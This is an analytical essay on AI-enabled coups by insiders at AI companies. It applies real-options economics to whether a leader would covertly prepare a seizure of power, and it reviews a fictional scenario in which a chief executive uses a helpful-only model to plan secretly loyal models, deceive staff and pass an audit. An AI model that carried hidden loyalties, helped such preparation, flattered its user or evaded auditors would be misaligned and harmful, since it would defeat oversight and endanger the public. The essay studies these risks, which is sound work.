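# Covert preparation for an AI-enabled seizure of power as a cheap option

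## The single-attempt calculation and its assumptions

An AI-enabled seizure of power occurs when one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to take control of one or more states by illegitimate means. Research on the subject developed alongside an older worry in AI safety, that AI systems might take power for themselves. Here the danger comes from the people who control the AI, which does what they want. Much of the work concerns insiders at the leading AI companies, from researchers to the chief executive, whose jobs give them access to the models, the training systems or the decisions.

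Many people find it hard to believe that an insider would try to seize power. They argue that success is unlikely, failure would be ruinous, and the people who run AI companies already have more than almost anyone could want. The argument looks strong when put as arithmetic, but it rests on assumptions that are easy to miss. One reply challenges these assumptions by arguing that an insider need not attempt anything today, and might instead take small, deniable steps that keep the possibility open.

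### What AI would change

Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he divides coups into two kinds. In a military coup, officers order troops to take key buildings and then declare themselves in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office lawfully removes the courts, legislators and other checks on their power until none is left, as happened in Venezuela over a decade or two.

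Seizing power and holding it both take a lot of help. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making everyone in uniform expect them to succeed. This is why plotters rush to the radio station, and why a minority can prevail over a larger force whose members dislike the plotters but cannot tell what their comrades are thinking. The same logic protects mature democracies, where coups are very rare. Each American officer expects the others to stand by the constitution, and a plotter could hardly raise the subject with them. Holding on to power also takes cooperation, and Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because too much of the country would not cooperate.

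In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this dependence on other people. Leaders could replace soldiers, officials and staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone and lack the qualms that lead human subordinates to refuse orders or leak them. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy far beyond anything their opponents could use. These risk factors reinforce each other. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce could order it to build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, and exclusive access to the best research systems would help keep auditors from finding those loyalties.

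A helpful-only model is a version of a model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it will help with a serious crime as readily as with ordinary tasks. A secret loyalty is a model's disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to users, operators or auditors.

Insiders are best placed to prepare covertly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Davidson pointed out that hundreds of people take part in building a frontier model, and that any of them might notice tampering and report it. If AI systems take over the research, those witnesses will no longer be there. Davidson estimates that a company able to run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level system could use one per cent of its computing power to run the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people looking for ways to take control. A chief executive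 could also use their ordinary authority to ask for unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability. Forethought doubts that employees could do much to stop this.

In April 2025 Forethought noted that all these risk factors depend on AI much stronger than what existed then, and that the two involving loyalty also depend on governments and armies using AI systems. The capability gap has shrunk since. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. This does not show how much of any army such systems control.

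There is no evidence that any leader of an AI company is preparing to seize power. The scenarios in this literature are invented, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a note that its scenario is not meant to refer to any real-world actors. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since covert preparations would be designed to leave none, but it is also no reason to suspect anyone. The argument is about the incentives that come with certain jobs, whoever holds them.

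### The sceptic's arithmetic

Let the insider's present life, including the future it is heading for, be worth 0. A successful seizure brings a gain V, a failed one a loss L, and the chance of success is p. The expected value of making one attempt, now, is

pV − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero only if

p > L / (V + L).

Suppose that success would be exactly as good for the insider as failure would be bad, so that V = L = 100, and that the attempt has one chance in ten. Its expected value is 10 − 90 = −80. The chance of success would have to pass one half before the attempt was worth making at all. Only the ratio between gain and loss matters for that threshold (doubling both leaves it where it was), but the ratio matters a great deal:

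| Gain V | Loss L | Chance of success needed | Expected value at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | −80 |
| 100 | 400 | 80% | −350 |
| 100 | 900 | 90% | −800 |
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 1% | +910 |

Sceptics place lab leaders in the rows where L is large. A junior researcher who tried to seize power and failed could expect to lose their liberty, but the head of a leading company would also lose their fortune, their reputation and the company itself.

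The choice of zero point also helps the sceptic, because V includes only what a seizure would add to the best benign alternative. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024) deals with AI systems that might try to take over, not with people, but the incentives are similar. The consequences of failure hardly matter when success is close to certain, but when it is well short of certain, Carlsmith argues, the choice depends on how bad failure would be and how much better success is than the best benign alternative. For the head of an AI company, that alternative is to gain more money and influence lawfully for as long as the company does well.

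Diminishing returns also affect the calculation. People are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* takes this point from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where it helps explain why states with a military edge so often leave it unused. For example, a gamble might either multiply a fortune by ten or destroy nine tenths of it. In dollars, the gain is ten times the loss, so any chance of success above one in eleven is good enough. If the value a person gets from money rises with its logarithm, as economists often assume, the gain and the loss are equal and the chance has to exceed one half.

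All this makes a large L plausible, but it does not make V small, and the last row of the table is a problem for the sceptic. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country leading in AI could end in effective control over the rest of the world, and that AI systems could keep the new ruler's goals in force indefinitely. That much power is no use to somebody who wants a comfortable life, but it might be to somebody with plans for humanity, for whom the returns need not diminish much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson found it psychologically believable that a leader who already has great power could have this kind of motive, if they were sure that AI could transform the world for the better and saw the government doing damage. Nobody outside can measure V or L for a particular person, and I doubt the person could either.

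The calculation so far also leaves out conscience. Carlsmith distinguishes an agent's attitude to the result of a takeover from its attitude to what it would have to do along the way. If M is the insider's aversion to those acts, which counts against the attempt whether it succeeds or fails, the condition becomes p > (L + M) / (V + L). With V = L = 100 and M = 20, the threshold rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If M is larger than V, no chance of success is high enough. M probably exceeds V for most people, including lab leaders, though Davidson expects those who do seek power to be unusually narcissistic or Machiavellian, which implies that their M is low.

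Most of the sceptic's confidence comes from p in any case. Davidson grants that in a stable democracy the idea of seizing power may simply not occur to people, because it could not work and because those who dwell on it risk letting it show. But this protection lasts only as long as the attempt is hopeless. If AI creates a real opening, the thought starts to have an upside. (The p in the formula is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is a different thing from the chance that a takeover happens. Asked about the latter for the United States, Davidson declined to give a figure, beyond not being confident that it was below 1 per cent.)

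### What the sum takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the insider chooses only once, either attempting a seizure now or dropping the idea for good. Davidson expects a much more gradual process. In the account given to 80,000 Hours, someone who already has a fair amount of power keeps seeking more, each time for some nearer purpose, and considers a seizure only very late, when they already have most of the means. Forethought adds that many potential usurpers may be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. It sees some hope in this, since safeguards that prevent such openings would then stop most attempts. But the same premise weakens the sceptic's calculation, because an expected value of −80 today is a poor guide to what an opportunist will do when an opening comes. If keeping that opening possible takes little effort or risk, preparing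 for it could be worthwhile even for someone who would never gamble now.

The calculation assigns the same loss, L, to failure at any stage. But an insider whose coup fails with armed drones over the capital is in a very different position from one caught years earlier with unapproved access. Davidson's examples of early steps are all things an executive could defend on other grounds: not reporting an impressive new strategic capability when the duty to report is ambiguous, writing a model's rules of behaviour so that it ends up following a small group, and running an undisclosed project on how to lobby Congress. Discovery at that stage might lead to embarrassment or dismissal, or to much worse if investigators found a hidden loyalty with no innocent explanation. The formula doesn't account for how far the early loss falls short of L, which depends on evidence and law.

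The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays fixed. A p of 0.1 can mean that every attempt has a one-in-ten chance whatever the circumstances, or that the attempt would be sure to work in one possible future out of ten and hopeless in the other nine. The calculation gives −80 in both cases because it assumes the insider must choose before finding out which future has arrived. Plotters in the past learned about their chances by sounding out colleagues, and every such conversation could end in arrest. An insider at an AI company could learn some relevant facts with less danger, such as how far the company's models are ahead of its rivals' and whether the army has begun to replace soldiers with machines that run on those models.

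## How a preparatory step changes the calculation

An insider who can learn more before deciding whether to attempt a seizure of power holds what financial traders call an option, which is the ability, but not the obligation, to act later. Economists call it a real option when the act is a costly, hard-to-reverse step in the world, such as building a factory or felling a forest. They have studied how to value such options since the 1970s. Their results explain why preparation can be worthwhile even when an attempt today would be hopeless, and also why it may still not be.

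### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The theory began with environmental decisions. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces a forest's uncertain value with its expected value makes irreversible choices more often than is optimal, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity, which is a reason to restrict it.

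Anthony Fisher later restated the argument in its simplest form. In the model that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes, someone can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods, cannot undo development, and learns what each use is worth at the start of the second period. Suppose that a forest will turn out to be worth either 200 or nothing if it is left standing, with equal chances, and that farmland in its place would certainly be worth 110. An owner who has to settle the matter now compares 110 with an average of 100 and clears the forest. An owner who can wait will keep the forest if it is worth 200 and clear it if it isn't, which is worth 155 on average (ignoring what the land yields in the meantime). In general, for any two uses A and B,

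E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

The left side is the expected value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the value of choosing beforehand the use that looks better on average. The difference, 45 in the example, is the option value. Fisher shows that it is never negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway.

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. In a passage quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, they argue that this lost option is a cost of the investment. Fisher found their model formally equivalent to the environmental one. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two measures. The environmental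 one captures the value of learning if the land is preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's captures the net value of preserving it when one expects to learn. The two are equal for an insider whose attempt would have negative value without further knowledge, because all the value of waiting then comes from what the insider might learn.

According to *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003), waiting has value when the investor is uncertain what the project will bring, cannot fully recover the money spent, and has some freedom over when to invest. *Real Options at Bell Canada* (Boyer and Gravel, 2003) states that, for a simple project, the ordinary one-shot rule is adequate if the manager can reverse the decision at negligible cost or if the opportunity is now or never.

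A seizure of power clearly meets two of the conditions, because a coup attempt cannot be undone and nobody knows how much armies will depend on AI in ten years. The ability to delay is more doubtful, since the insider might lose their job or someone else might seize power first. But the single-attempt calculation excludes any possibility of delay.

Waiting can be the better choice even when acting now has a positive expected value. Boyer and Gravel describe a $1,600 million investment that would bring a net gain of $60 million if made today. The price of the product may rise or fall by half in each of the next two years. A firm that waits, and invests only if the price has risen twice, holds an opportunity worth $441 million. Similarly, suppose a would-be usurper has a 90 per cent chance of success in half of all possible futures and a 20 per cent chance in the other half. With V = L = 100,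 an attempt made blindly now is worth +10, while finding out first which kind of future it is, and acting only if the chance is 90 per cent, is worth +40. Thinking in options therefore at first discourages an attempt today, including some attempts that are worthwhile under the sceptic's formula.

### Paying for a first stage

Waiting of this kind requires no action. The reply to the sceptic is the stronger claim that an insider may have reason to act now to prepare for an attempt that will probably never happen. The closest precedent for such preparation is research and development.

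Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, analyse projects that a sponsor pays for in stages. The sponsor receives the benefit only at the end and can stop at any point. Each stage brings the project closer to completion and helps the sponsor judge whether completing it is worthwhile. For example, an oil company might pay for a cheap seismic test on a field where it expects drilling to lose money, because it will drill only if the result is encouraging.

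Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, used this approach to ask whether the American government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They thought the public debate had the question wrong. People were asking whether to launch a crash programme, when they should have asked whether the fuel looked promising enough for a further look. In their two-stage example, the first stage costs K₁ and the second K₂. The expected reward is R, but completing the first stage reveals whether it will be higher or lower than that by an amount σ, with equal chances. A sponsor who must decide once and for all should refuse if R is less than K₁ + K₂. A sponsor who will stop on bad news pays for the second stage only half the time, and should start if

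R + σ > 2K₁ + K₂.

Suppose the first stage costs K₁ = 10, the second costs K₂ = 100, and the prize is equally likely to be worth σ = 40 more or less than its average of R = 100. Committing to both stages at the start loses 10 on average. The first stage is still worth funding if the sponsor can learn the prize's value before deciding on the second. The sponsor then has an even chance of spending 100 on something worth 140, and can otherwise stop. That chance is worth 20, so the expected gain after paying for the first stage is 10. If σ were only 10, the first stage would lose 5 on average.

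Roberts and Weitzman derive a general rule for a project with many stages. Let μ be the expected final benefit, σ the standard deviation of that benefit and C the expected cost of finishing. They assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that the sponsor can stop at any moment, and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The sponsor should then carry on as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

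The right side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ. When σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the rule can favour continuing a project whose expected final benefit is negative, even before counting the cost of getting there. With C = 10 and σ = 20, the sponsor should continue unless the expected benefit falls below about −10. The sponsor never incurs that loss, because it would stop first. In their main estimate for synthetic fuel, Weitzman and colleagues found it worth continuing the subsidy as long as the fuel's expected cost was less than $11 a barrel above the price of imported oil.

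Copeland and Keenan (1998), writing for managers, describe a $100 million factory that loses $20 million on average if the firm must commit to it all at once. The project becomes worth $7.5 million if the firm can first spend $10 million on a pilot, even though the delayed factory then costs $110 million. But they warn that flexibility is most valuable when a project is close to breaking even, and that no amount of it will save a project with a strongly negative value. A seizure worth −80 on average is such a project if the chance of success is the same in every possible future. But if the chance is concentrated in a few futures, a seizure has a positive value in some of them despite the negative average.

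Covert preparation also differs from laboratory research, in which the work itself produces much of the information. Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty that resolves only as the investment proceeds, such as how much labour and material a project will need, from uncertainty about outside matters, such as the price of those inputs. The information a would-be usurper most needs is mostly about matters outside their control, and they can get it by keeping their job and reading the news. The value of a preparatory step therefore has to come mainly from making an attempt more likely to succeed when an opportunity arises.

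### The value of preparing

None of these economists wrote about seizures of power. The following model borrows their reasoning but is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

An insider takes one preparatory step today. There is a chance h of exposure, in which somebody discovers the preparation before any attempt and the insider suffers a penalty D and loses the option. If nobody discovers it, conditions turn favourable with chance q, and the insider exercises the option by attempting a seizure, which succeeds with chance s. (If the step relies on a secretly loyal model, s has to allow for the risk that the model betrays its principal.) If conditions don't turn favourable, the insider makes no attempt and continues an ordinary life, worth 0. Whatever happens later, the step also reduces the insider's payoff by k, for the money, effort or unease it involves.

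It is easiest to work backwards. An attempt in favourable conditions is worth sV − (1 − s)L. The insider gets that far only if the preparation has stayed hidden and conditions have turned, which has a chance of (1 − h)q. Subtracting the expected penalty and the direct cost gives

value of preparing = (1 − h) q [sV − (1 − s)L] − hD − k.

The last two terms are the premium, which is what the insider gives up to create and keep the option. The formula applies only when the expression in square brackets is above zero. Otherwise the insider would never use the option and would gain nothing from the premium.

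Let V = L = 100 as before, with q = 0.1, s = 0.8, h = 0.05, D = 40 and k = 0. An attempt in favourable conditions is worth 80 − 20 = 60. The chance of those conditions arising is 0.1, which lowers the value to 6, and the risk of exposure reduces it to 5.7. Subtracting the expected penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2 gives preparation a value of +3.7.

This is consistent with the sceptic's figures. An attempt made today, without knowing which future will come, could have an 80 per cent chance of success in one future out of ten and about a 2 per cent chance in each of the others. The average is p = 0.1, which makes the attempt worth −80. Someone facing these odds should refuse to act now but stands to gain a little by preparing.

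The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the base example | Value of preparing |
|---|---|
| None | +3.7 |
| Penalty for exposure D = 100 | +0.7 |
| Chance of favourable conditions q = 0.03 | −0.3 |
| Aversion to the acts a seizure requires M = 20 | +1.8 |
| Gain V = 900 | +64.5 |
| Loss L = 400 | −2.0 |

With D = 40, preparing breaks even when the chance of exposure is about 13 per cent. If exposure is as bad as a failed coup, so that D = 100, the break-even point falls to 5.7 per cent. A credible innocent explanation for a step therefore matters a great deal, because it lowers D as well as h. But an insider who stands to gain nine times as much as they could lose would accept a chance of exposure above 60 per cent.

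The last row of the table supports the sceptic. With L = 400, even an attempt with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth nothing, so there is no point in preparing for it. The value of preparing is a good reply to the objection that success is unlikely now, but a much weaker reply to the objection that lab leaders have too much to lose, unless AI might one day give them an opening that is close to certain. Conscience has a similar effect. Once M reaches 60 in the base example, the insider would not act even on the favourable opening, and an insider who knows this gains nothing by preparing.

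### Waiting without preparing

The figure of +3.7 is the value of preparing compared with giving up the idea altogether. But the insider could also stay in their job and wait, which carries no risk of exposure because there is nothing to find. If an unprepared insider would have a 55 per cent chance of success in favourable conditions, an attempt in those conditions would be worth 55 − 45 = 10. The chance of those conditions arising is one in ten, so waiting is worth 1.0 and preparing adds only 2.7. Preparing therefore stops being worthwhile at about an 11 per cent chance of exposure, down from 13 per cent.

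The value of preparing therefore depends largely on how much it improves the odds. If the chance of success without preparation were 50 per cent or less, an unprepared insider would gain nothing from the opening, so preparing would add the full 3.7. If that chance were above about 68 per cent, not preparing would be better. This might be the case for a chief executive with great authority over a company's AI systems, because the ordinary powers of the job could provide most of what preparation would.

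Preparing later is another possibility. If the insider could wait until conditions were clearly turning favourable and still prepare in time, they would run the risk of exposure in only one future out of ten. The value would then be

0.1 × [0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 40] = 5.5,

which beats the 3.7 from preparing at once. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to the preparation as well as to the attempt. A step that leaves evidence is partly irreversible, so there is value in putting it off. Early preparation makes sense mainly when the insider expects to lose the chance, perhaps because they might leave the company or because it plans to tighten its security. An announcement of stricter controls for next year could even give an insider a reason to prepare this year.

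### Exposure that lasts

So far the insider has faced the risk of exposure only once. Some preparations leave something to find for as long as they exist. Suppose that the chance of exposure is 3 per cent in each year. The chance that nobody has discovered the preparation after n years is 0.97ⁿ, and the value of a plan to hold the option for that long, with the other numbers as before, is

6 × 0.97ⁿ − 40 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) = 46 × 0.97ⁿ − 40.

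This is +4.6 for one year, +2.0 for three years and +0.7 for four. It falls below the 1.0 that the insider could have had by waiting unprepared during the fourth year, and turns negative in the fifth. Copeland and Keenan explain that an ordinary option gains value when it has longer to run, because more can happen before it expires. A covert option has this advantage too, since q may rise with time, but its holder takes on new risk every year.

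An insider who has prepared will not necessarily give up after five years, because only the risks still ahead matter to the next decision. The risks already survived are like the costs already spent in Roberts and Weitzman's projects. If the insider reaches the end of the fourth year undetected and expects to know within another year whether conditions are favourable, the calculation again gives +4.6, so a plan can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting.

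Abandoning the plan may not end the risk of discovery either. An insider can give up unapproved access and perhaps leave little evidence, but a hidden loyalty in a model that the company has already released is much harder to withdraw. If abandoning the plan still leaves a one-in-four chance of discovery, with a penalty of 40, its expected value falls from 0 to −10. Assuming that success is worth 100 and failure −100, the insider would then prefer an attempt at any chance of success above 45 per cent, rather than above 50. Evidence that the insider cannot destroy may therefore push them towards an attempt.

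### Wider uncertainty and the danger of misreading it

It can seem odd that uncertainty should make a dangerous plan more attractive. The reason is that the holder of an option can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones. In each row below, a blind attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and is worth −80. Only the spread of the chances differs:

| Chance of success in different futures | Value of the opening, before any premium | Value of preparing |
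|---|---|---|
| 10% in all of them | 0 | −2.0 |
| 50% in one out of five, nil in the rest | 0 | −2.0 |
| 80% in one out of ten, about 2% in the rest | 6 | +3.7 |
| 100% in one out of ten, nil in the rest | 10 | +7.5 |

Preparing is worth more when the chances of success are concentrated in fewer possible futures. Similarly, in Roberts and Weitzman's rule, greater uncertainty (a larger σ) lets the sponsor continue with a lower expected benefit. With AI, one source of such uncertainty is whether one company will gain a decisive lead. An insider who was sure that the leading companies would stay level would have little reason to prepare for one of them pulling ahead.

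However, the table applies only if the insider can tell which future has arrived. According to Rasmusen, a firm that can abandon a policy benefits from uncertainty about the policy's value but is hurt by noise in its own results, which makes it harder to learn when to abandon the policy. The noise could be severe in a coup, because officers and officials have strong reasons to hide what they expect one another to do.

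In the base example, even a small rate of error makes preparing a losing choice. An attempt in an unfavourable future, where the chance of success is about 2 per cent, is worth roughly −96. If the insider mistakes one in twenty of those futures for a favourable one, the mistakes lower the expected value of preparing by about 4.1, from +3.7 to −0.4. Preparing is worthwhile only if the insider recognises a bad opening more than 95 times in 100. People confident enough to plan a seizure may well overrate their ability to do this, which makes preparation a worse choice than it looks to them. Everyone else is still at risk, because these people might go ahead with a hopeless attempt.

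### Rivals who may move first

The ability to delay depends on other people. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, examines how the value of waiting changes when a competitor might act first and shrink or eliminate the opportunity for firms that wait. In the extreme case, where failing to act at once loses everything, the option to wait has no value and the ordinary one-shot calculation is correct.

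Other insiders, other companies or a head of state could all be rivals in a seizure of power. Let r be the chance that one of them closes off the opportunity before the insider can use it. This risk multiplies the expected gain from the opportunity by (1 − r) but leaves the expected penalty unchanged. With r = 0.3, the value of preparing falls from 3.7 to about 2.0, and it reaches zero when r is about 0.65. The value of waiting unprepared is also multiplied by (1 − r), so it falls from 1.0 to 0.7 when r = 0.3.

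But rivals also make doing nothing worse. If a rival's victory would be as bad for the insider as a failed coup of their own, a 30 per cent chance of it makes inaction worth −30. An immediate attempt that would forestall the rival is then better than waiting if its chance of success is above 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before. The sceptic's one-in-ten attempt is still not worth making, but somebody with a 40 per cent chance, who would have waited without the rival, could be tempted to act.

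Weeds finds that rivals may still delay when moving first gives only a temporary advantage and others respond quickly. In a patent race, for example, a firm that starts its research early may only prompt its competitor to start too, leaving them with equal chances, so both may prefer to wait. A successful seizure of power looks different because the winner could use the state to shut everyone else out, and on Weeds' analysis a lasting advantage encourages people to move early. Secrecy makes this worse. A firm can usually see that its competitor has built a plant, but an insider can only guess whether anyone else is preparing, and might prepare because of a false suspicion.

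### Can anyone put a number on a coup?

A critic might object that options theory does not apply here. Traders value options using the volatility of an asset's price, which they can estimate from past trading. Coups are one-off political events and have no price whose volatility could be measured.

That is a good objection to using a financial pricing formula. Copeland and Keenan note that the original techniques for valuing real options required the source of uncertainty to be something traded, such as oil or gold. They work by finding other securities with exactly the same payoff as the option, which nobody can do for a seizure of power. But Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't depend on a market or a measure of volatility. It depends only on someone learning something relevant while they can still choose. The formula for the value of preparing is a decision tree of this simpler kind, based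 on the insider's own estimates. Copeland and Keenan complain that decision trees give no guidance on how to adjust for risk, but V, L and D already include the insider's attitude to risk because they stand for what each outcome is worth to the insider. The formula leaves out impatience, which would reduce the value of an opening many years away.

The lack of reliable probabilities is a more serious problem. The OECD discusses it in connection with climate policy, where the chances of catastrophe may be unknown, and concludes that the framework remains relevant if waiting can reveal better information about them. It cannot supply a figure for q, though, and the 0.1 in the base example is made up. What the formula can do is show how large q would have to be. Preparing beats giving up the idea if

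q > (hD + k) / ((1 − h)[sV − (1 − s)L]),

which with the other base figures means a chance of favourable conditions above 3.5 per cent. To beat waiting unprepared, it has to be above about 4.3 per cent. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the true figure is 2 per cent or 6, so the model cannot establish that any actual insider would gain by preparing. Outsiders are better placed to judge the chance of exposure and the penalty, which depend on such things as how closely a company logs the use of its models and what the law treats as a crime before any attempt has begun.

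## The 2025 scenario of a chief executive who prepares first and decides later

The most detailed account of an insider who prepares now and decides later is a fictional scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Alex Kastner wrote it in October 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and it draws heavily on Forethought's work on coups. The setting comes from *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research with a series of models, Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5, each of which helps to build the next. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the AIs escape human control and one in which they are controlled by a committee where the government has strong influence. In Kastner's story, OpenBrain's chief executive takes control of the AIs before the committee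 can.

### Four assumptions and a wide estimate

The scenario depends on four assumptions. AI companies learn in time to give their models the goals they intend. It remains hard to check what goals a finished model has, so nobody discovers the plot. One company in one country holds a commanding lead. The head of that company is hungry for power and, when the opportunity comes, decides to take over.

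Kastner admits a tension between the first two, because a company that cannot tell what goals its models have will struggle to know whether it gave them the right ones. The story's introduction also concedes the assumption about alignment may well be false, and the group has since become gloomier about it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and warned that companies were not on track to align it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control it. Governments might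 still make alignment succeed by coordinating a slowdown, but officials would then probably watch the company closely, which would make this kind of seizure less likely.

So far no single company has led the race as OpenBrain does in the story. At the start of 2026 the project saw several companies competing for first place, and its follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. But Cotra expects a lead of a few months to matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a company will make much more progress in that time. The current close race is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since OpenBrain's lead in the story is only three to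 six months.

Estimates by members of the AI Futures Project of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves. These estimates cover every route to that outcome, and the scenario is only one of them. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, largely because the company's own government can notice its growing power and intervene. On this view, an executive is more dangerous working with a president than against one. Both sets of estimates rest largely on intuition, and neither is the p in the single-attempt calculation.

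### Three decisions in two months

In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive is sure that superintelligence is close and that the government hasn't noticed. He expects officials to notice soon and then to nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. He wants a splendid future for humankind and also likes being in control, so he has two reasons not to let officials push him aside.

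The chief executive begins by asking whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to himself. He lacks the skill to do it and is afraid to ask an engineer, but he has a helpful-only model that keeps no record of what he asks. Unlike sounding out a colleague, asking the model carries almost no risk, and he could drop the idea the same evening.

Over the following weeks he collects administrative permissions in case he decides to go ahead, and tells the model to work out the details and wait for his order. He has learned nothing new about the government, but the more he discusses the plan with the model, the more he believes that it could work and that he could plausibly deny it if something went wrong. The permissions are also easy for him to get. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes in a discussion of insider threats that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls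 and can justify unusual access. He could give the permissions back later, but perhaps could not hide that he had asked for them.

There is some reason to doubt his confidence, because it came from Agent-3. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 tends to tell users what they want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge. The later story assumes better alignment, so its Agent-3 may be more candid. Still, an executive who relies on one obliging adviser could easily underestimate the chance of exposure and overestimate the strength of his excuses.

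The third decision comes in August. The White House now understands what is happening, and calls for oversight are growing. The executive holds officials off by warning about slowing progress and about China, but he feels he is running out of time. "Better to act now," he thinks, and he gives the order, leaving for later whether and how to use the loyal AIs. He still doesn't know what form the oversight will take or what he would do with the power.

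This step is much riskier for him than the others. To get the remaining access, he has to involve a few compliant employees, who believe they are helping with a confidential investigation but could later describe what he asked them to do. The step also produces a hidden loyalty, which is much harder to explain away than a request for access, so he loses the deniability he counted on in July.

It is less clear whether he can still undo the preparation. If the loyalty works as he intends, he could order Agent-4 to build a successor without it, which would end the preparation, though the evidence in Agent-4 would remain. He never considers this. By the end of August, according to the story, he has reached "an essentially winning position", so what he thinks of as preparation has already taken him most of the way to seizing power.

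### Why a closing window favours early preparation

The executive turns out to be right about the government. Later in 2027, the President creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives that makes decisions by vote, and the executive loses his special access. If he had waited until then, he could not have prepared.

In the base example of the option calculation, preparing at once was worth 3.7, and putting it off until conditions turned favourable was worth 5.5. The second figure assumes that the insider will still be able to prepare when the time comes. Let c be the chance of that. An insider who waits and finds the way barred can only make an unprepared attempt, a prospect worth 1.0, so waiting is worth

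5.5c + 1.0(1 − c).

This falls below 3.7 when c is less than 60 per cent. If the new oversight also removes the ordinary powers that made an unprepared attempt worth anything, the 1.0 becomes 0 and the threshold rises to about 67 per cent. In August, the executive would probably have put c well below both figures.

The deadline applies only to making the AIs loyal, which requires permissions that the committee can withdraw. Using the loyal AIs later requires only the model, which the committee itself wants to keep running. An insider in this position therefore has reason to hurry the preparation but not the attempt.

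But all this depends on the assumption that auditors cannot find a hidden loyalty once it exists. Suppose that the new overseers do examine the models, before any opening arrives, and have a chance a of discovering what the insider has done. With the other numbers unchanged, preparing is worth

43.7(1 − a) − 40,

which is zero when a is about 8.5 per cent. Measured against waiting unprepared, the break-even point is only 6 per cent. Fear of future oversight therefore encourages early preparation if the oversight will only restrict access, and discourages it if there is even a modest prospect that inspectors will look back at what has already happened. In the story rival companies do demand an audit in early 2028, and the test comes back clean because by then the AI is far more capable than its auditors. A reader who doubts that part should also doubt that acting in August was wise.

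The United States had nothing like the story's committee in the autumn of 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, says the commitment that company heads signed at the White House on 29 September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. An executive who expected stricter rules would be in roughly the same position as the story's chief executive in July 2027, with an opportunity and some reason to think it will not last.

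### Could quiet influence carry the plan through?

After August the plan relies on politics. Agent-5 and the committee it influences persuade the government to merge the country's AI projects into one, which removes OpenBrain's American rivals. By late 2028 Agent-5 writes the executive's speeches, advises him on his appearance, undermines his opponents at important moments and slightly biases social media in his favour. A friend of his wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser.

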